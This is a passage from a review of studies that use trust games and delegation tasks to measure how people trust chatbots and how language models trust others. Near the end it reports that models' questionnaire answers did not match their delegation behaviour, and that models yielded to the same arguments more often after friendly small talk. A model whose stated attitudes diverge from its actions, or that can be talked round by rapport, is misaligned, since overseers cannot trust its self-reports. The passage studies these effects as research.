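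The researchers varied how humanlike the chatbot seemed. The most humanlike version had a name, wrote informally with emojis, varied its response speed and tried to build a relationship. The least humanlike version had a robot icon and kept to a neutral, factual tone. People rated the first version 0.39 points more humanlike than the second on a five-point scale and wrote more to it.

They did not send it more points. The difference between the two versions was 0.002 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out a difference as large as 0.2. This result pools all six countries. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to detect only fairly large effects, so an increase in one country could have offset a decrease in another. All four researchers were at Google when they did this work, and Google sells chatbots and has an interest in the answer.

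The instructions may also have limited the effect of a friendly manner, because they told participants that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points. Anyone who took this literally would expect nothing back, however warm the conversation had been. No group invested with a human trustee, so the experiment doesn't show whether people trust a chatbot less than they trust a person.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say that GPT-4o's decision was not predetermined, but they don't report how much it returned. In the 2024 comparison of five model families, GPT-4o with plain instructions returned about 94 of the 150 dollars it received. If it did the same here, a person who sent 50 points would have ended with about 144, and most people could have earned more by sending more. If it was also instructed to maximise its own points, it might have kept everything. Without knowing how much it returned,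 we can't tell whether cautious investors were sensible or lost out.

### Do unpaid answers reveal anything?

Economists pay participants because people can claim to be trusting when no money is at stake. The money that models send is nearly always imaginary, so one could object that the amounts reveal no preference.

Johnson and Obradovich (2022), in *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, tried to meet this objection. (This is not the Johnson of the meta-analysis.) In two experiments, they ran hundreds of trust games between an OpenAI language model and one of the researchers. Some games were hypothetical and others offered the model real incentives. The model showed more trust with real incentives in the first experiment, and again in the second, after the researchers had automated play and made the wording more uniform. The size of the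 stakes seemed to make no difference.

The experiments also included a control with no other person involved, in which the model consistently chose a certain option over an uncertain one, so a preference for uncertainty doesn't explain its trust. Generosity still might explain it, as it might in the later comparison of trust with an ordinary bet, which used GPT-4's personas.

A "real" incentive is harder to define for a model, which cannot check whether a promised reward exists. If the paid and unpaid games had used exactly the same text, the answers would have come from the same distribution, so any difference beyond chance must come from the words that described the incentive. The experiments therefore show that this model responded to being told about incentives, a result that concerns wording as much as stakes.

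This argument also weakens the original objection. If a model can't distinguish imaginary money from real money, its unpaid answers predict what it would do with a real account as well as paid ones do, provided the experiment's prompt resembles the real task's. It may not, since a prompt that announces an experiment looks very different from a supplier's invoice.

Unpaid answers can't establish that a model has a preference of its own that stays the same across prompts, and paying the model would not solve that problem. Personas, orders to trust and stated objectives all change the amounts, sometimes from one extreme to the other.

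### Do models recite the famous experiment?

A model could also send half of its money because it has read that people did so in Berg and colleagues' experiment. One sign of this is that several chat models return two thirds of what they receive even when the trustee starts with nothing. Returning two thirds leaves both players with equal amounts only if they start with the same sum, as they did in the original version.

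But a model can recognise an experiment without reproducing its results. DeepSeek V3.2 nearly always identified the original study but agreed poorly with its statistical conclusions. The training data for Moon and colleagues' models could also have included the published results on political favouritism, but without the extra prompting, Mistral-Small showed almost no such favouritism in the 2015 version.

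Moon and colleagues accept that their simulations depend on training data. They expect characters from around 2015 to 2021 to be realistic because the models learned from conversations written in those years, and they would not expect the same of characters from 1950. A model that has learned how partisans talk about each other may predict how they would treat each other in a new game, but a model that has only memorised a table of results can't. In a published game, however, both would give similar answers, which makes them hard to tell apart.

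Disguising the game is one way to tell them apart. Dong and colleagues' published stories don't mention a trust game and involve thousands of dollars instead of ten, while the plain version names the game in its first line. But the researchers don't report how transfers compare between the two.

A more decisive test would change the rules so that the remembered answer is bad. If the experimenter halved the transfer instead of tripling it, the trustee would receive only 50 cents for every dollar sent, and the investor would lose money even if the trustee returned all of it. A model that still sent half would probably be repeating the remembered answer, or at least not taking the new rules into account.

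### How much of trust the game captures

In *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, Plebe (2026) argues that even a well-run trust game covers only a narrow part of trust. The investor makes a few numerical choices with fixed payoffs, whereas people and models who work together rely on requests, promises, explanations and feedback. She also cites a debate about whether the game measures trust alone or also captures attitudes to risk and expectations of repayment.

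Dictator controls, lotteries and direct questions about expected returns can separate some of that mixture, but no control can make the game measure trust in another person's competence. A trustee in the game can always repay, so the investor only has to judge whether it will. Someone who delegates a task must also judge whether the other person is able to do it.

In Plebe's alternative, a model has a team of six workers in a burning building, on a farm or in a school. The model decides whether to trust the available worker with each task, then receives the result and updates its notes. Plebe tested 19 models, the newest from 2025, and also gave them a standard questionnaire about trusting others.

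| Model | Tasks entrusted | Range across the three settings | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 74% | 3 points | lowest of all |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 2 points | not an outlier |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 19 points | not an outlier |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24% | 17 points | among the highest |

The models' questionnaire answers did not predict delegation. Plebe suggests that models agree with statements such as "It is easy for me to trust others", whatever they do afterwards, because developers train them to sound cooperative.

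Plebe's delegation rates are also ambiguous. At the difficulty she chose, three of the six workers are suited to each task, and the model sees how every worker performs on every task before its first decision. A perfect judge would therefore accept about half of the workers on offer. GPT-4o-mini's steady 49% could reflect a stable willingness to trust, as Plebe suggests, or good judgement. Llama 2 7B is a clearer case, because it entrusted unsuitable workers far more often than any other model.

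Plebe's models did not play the trust game, so her results don't show that transfers fail to predict delegation. Buyl and colleagues did compare investment with other measures, including a questionnaire designed for close relationships and how often a model changed its answer to a contentious question after its partner argued against it. They ranked about two dozen ways of building trust by their effect on each measure. The rankings agreed within each kind of measure, but correlations between kinds ranged from low to strongly negative. Small talk combined with a trusting instruction ranked highest for persuasion and lowest for investment.

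These correlations compare ways of prompting, averaged over three models, so they don't show that a model that invests more is harder to persuade. Most of the investment questions were also not trust games. The correlations are still a reason not to use transfers as a safety check. In the persuasion tests, the models gave in to the same arguments more often when friendly small talk came first.
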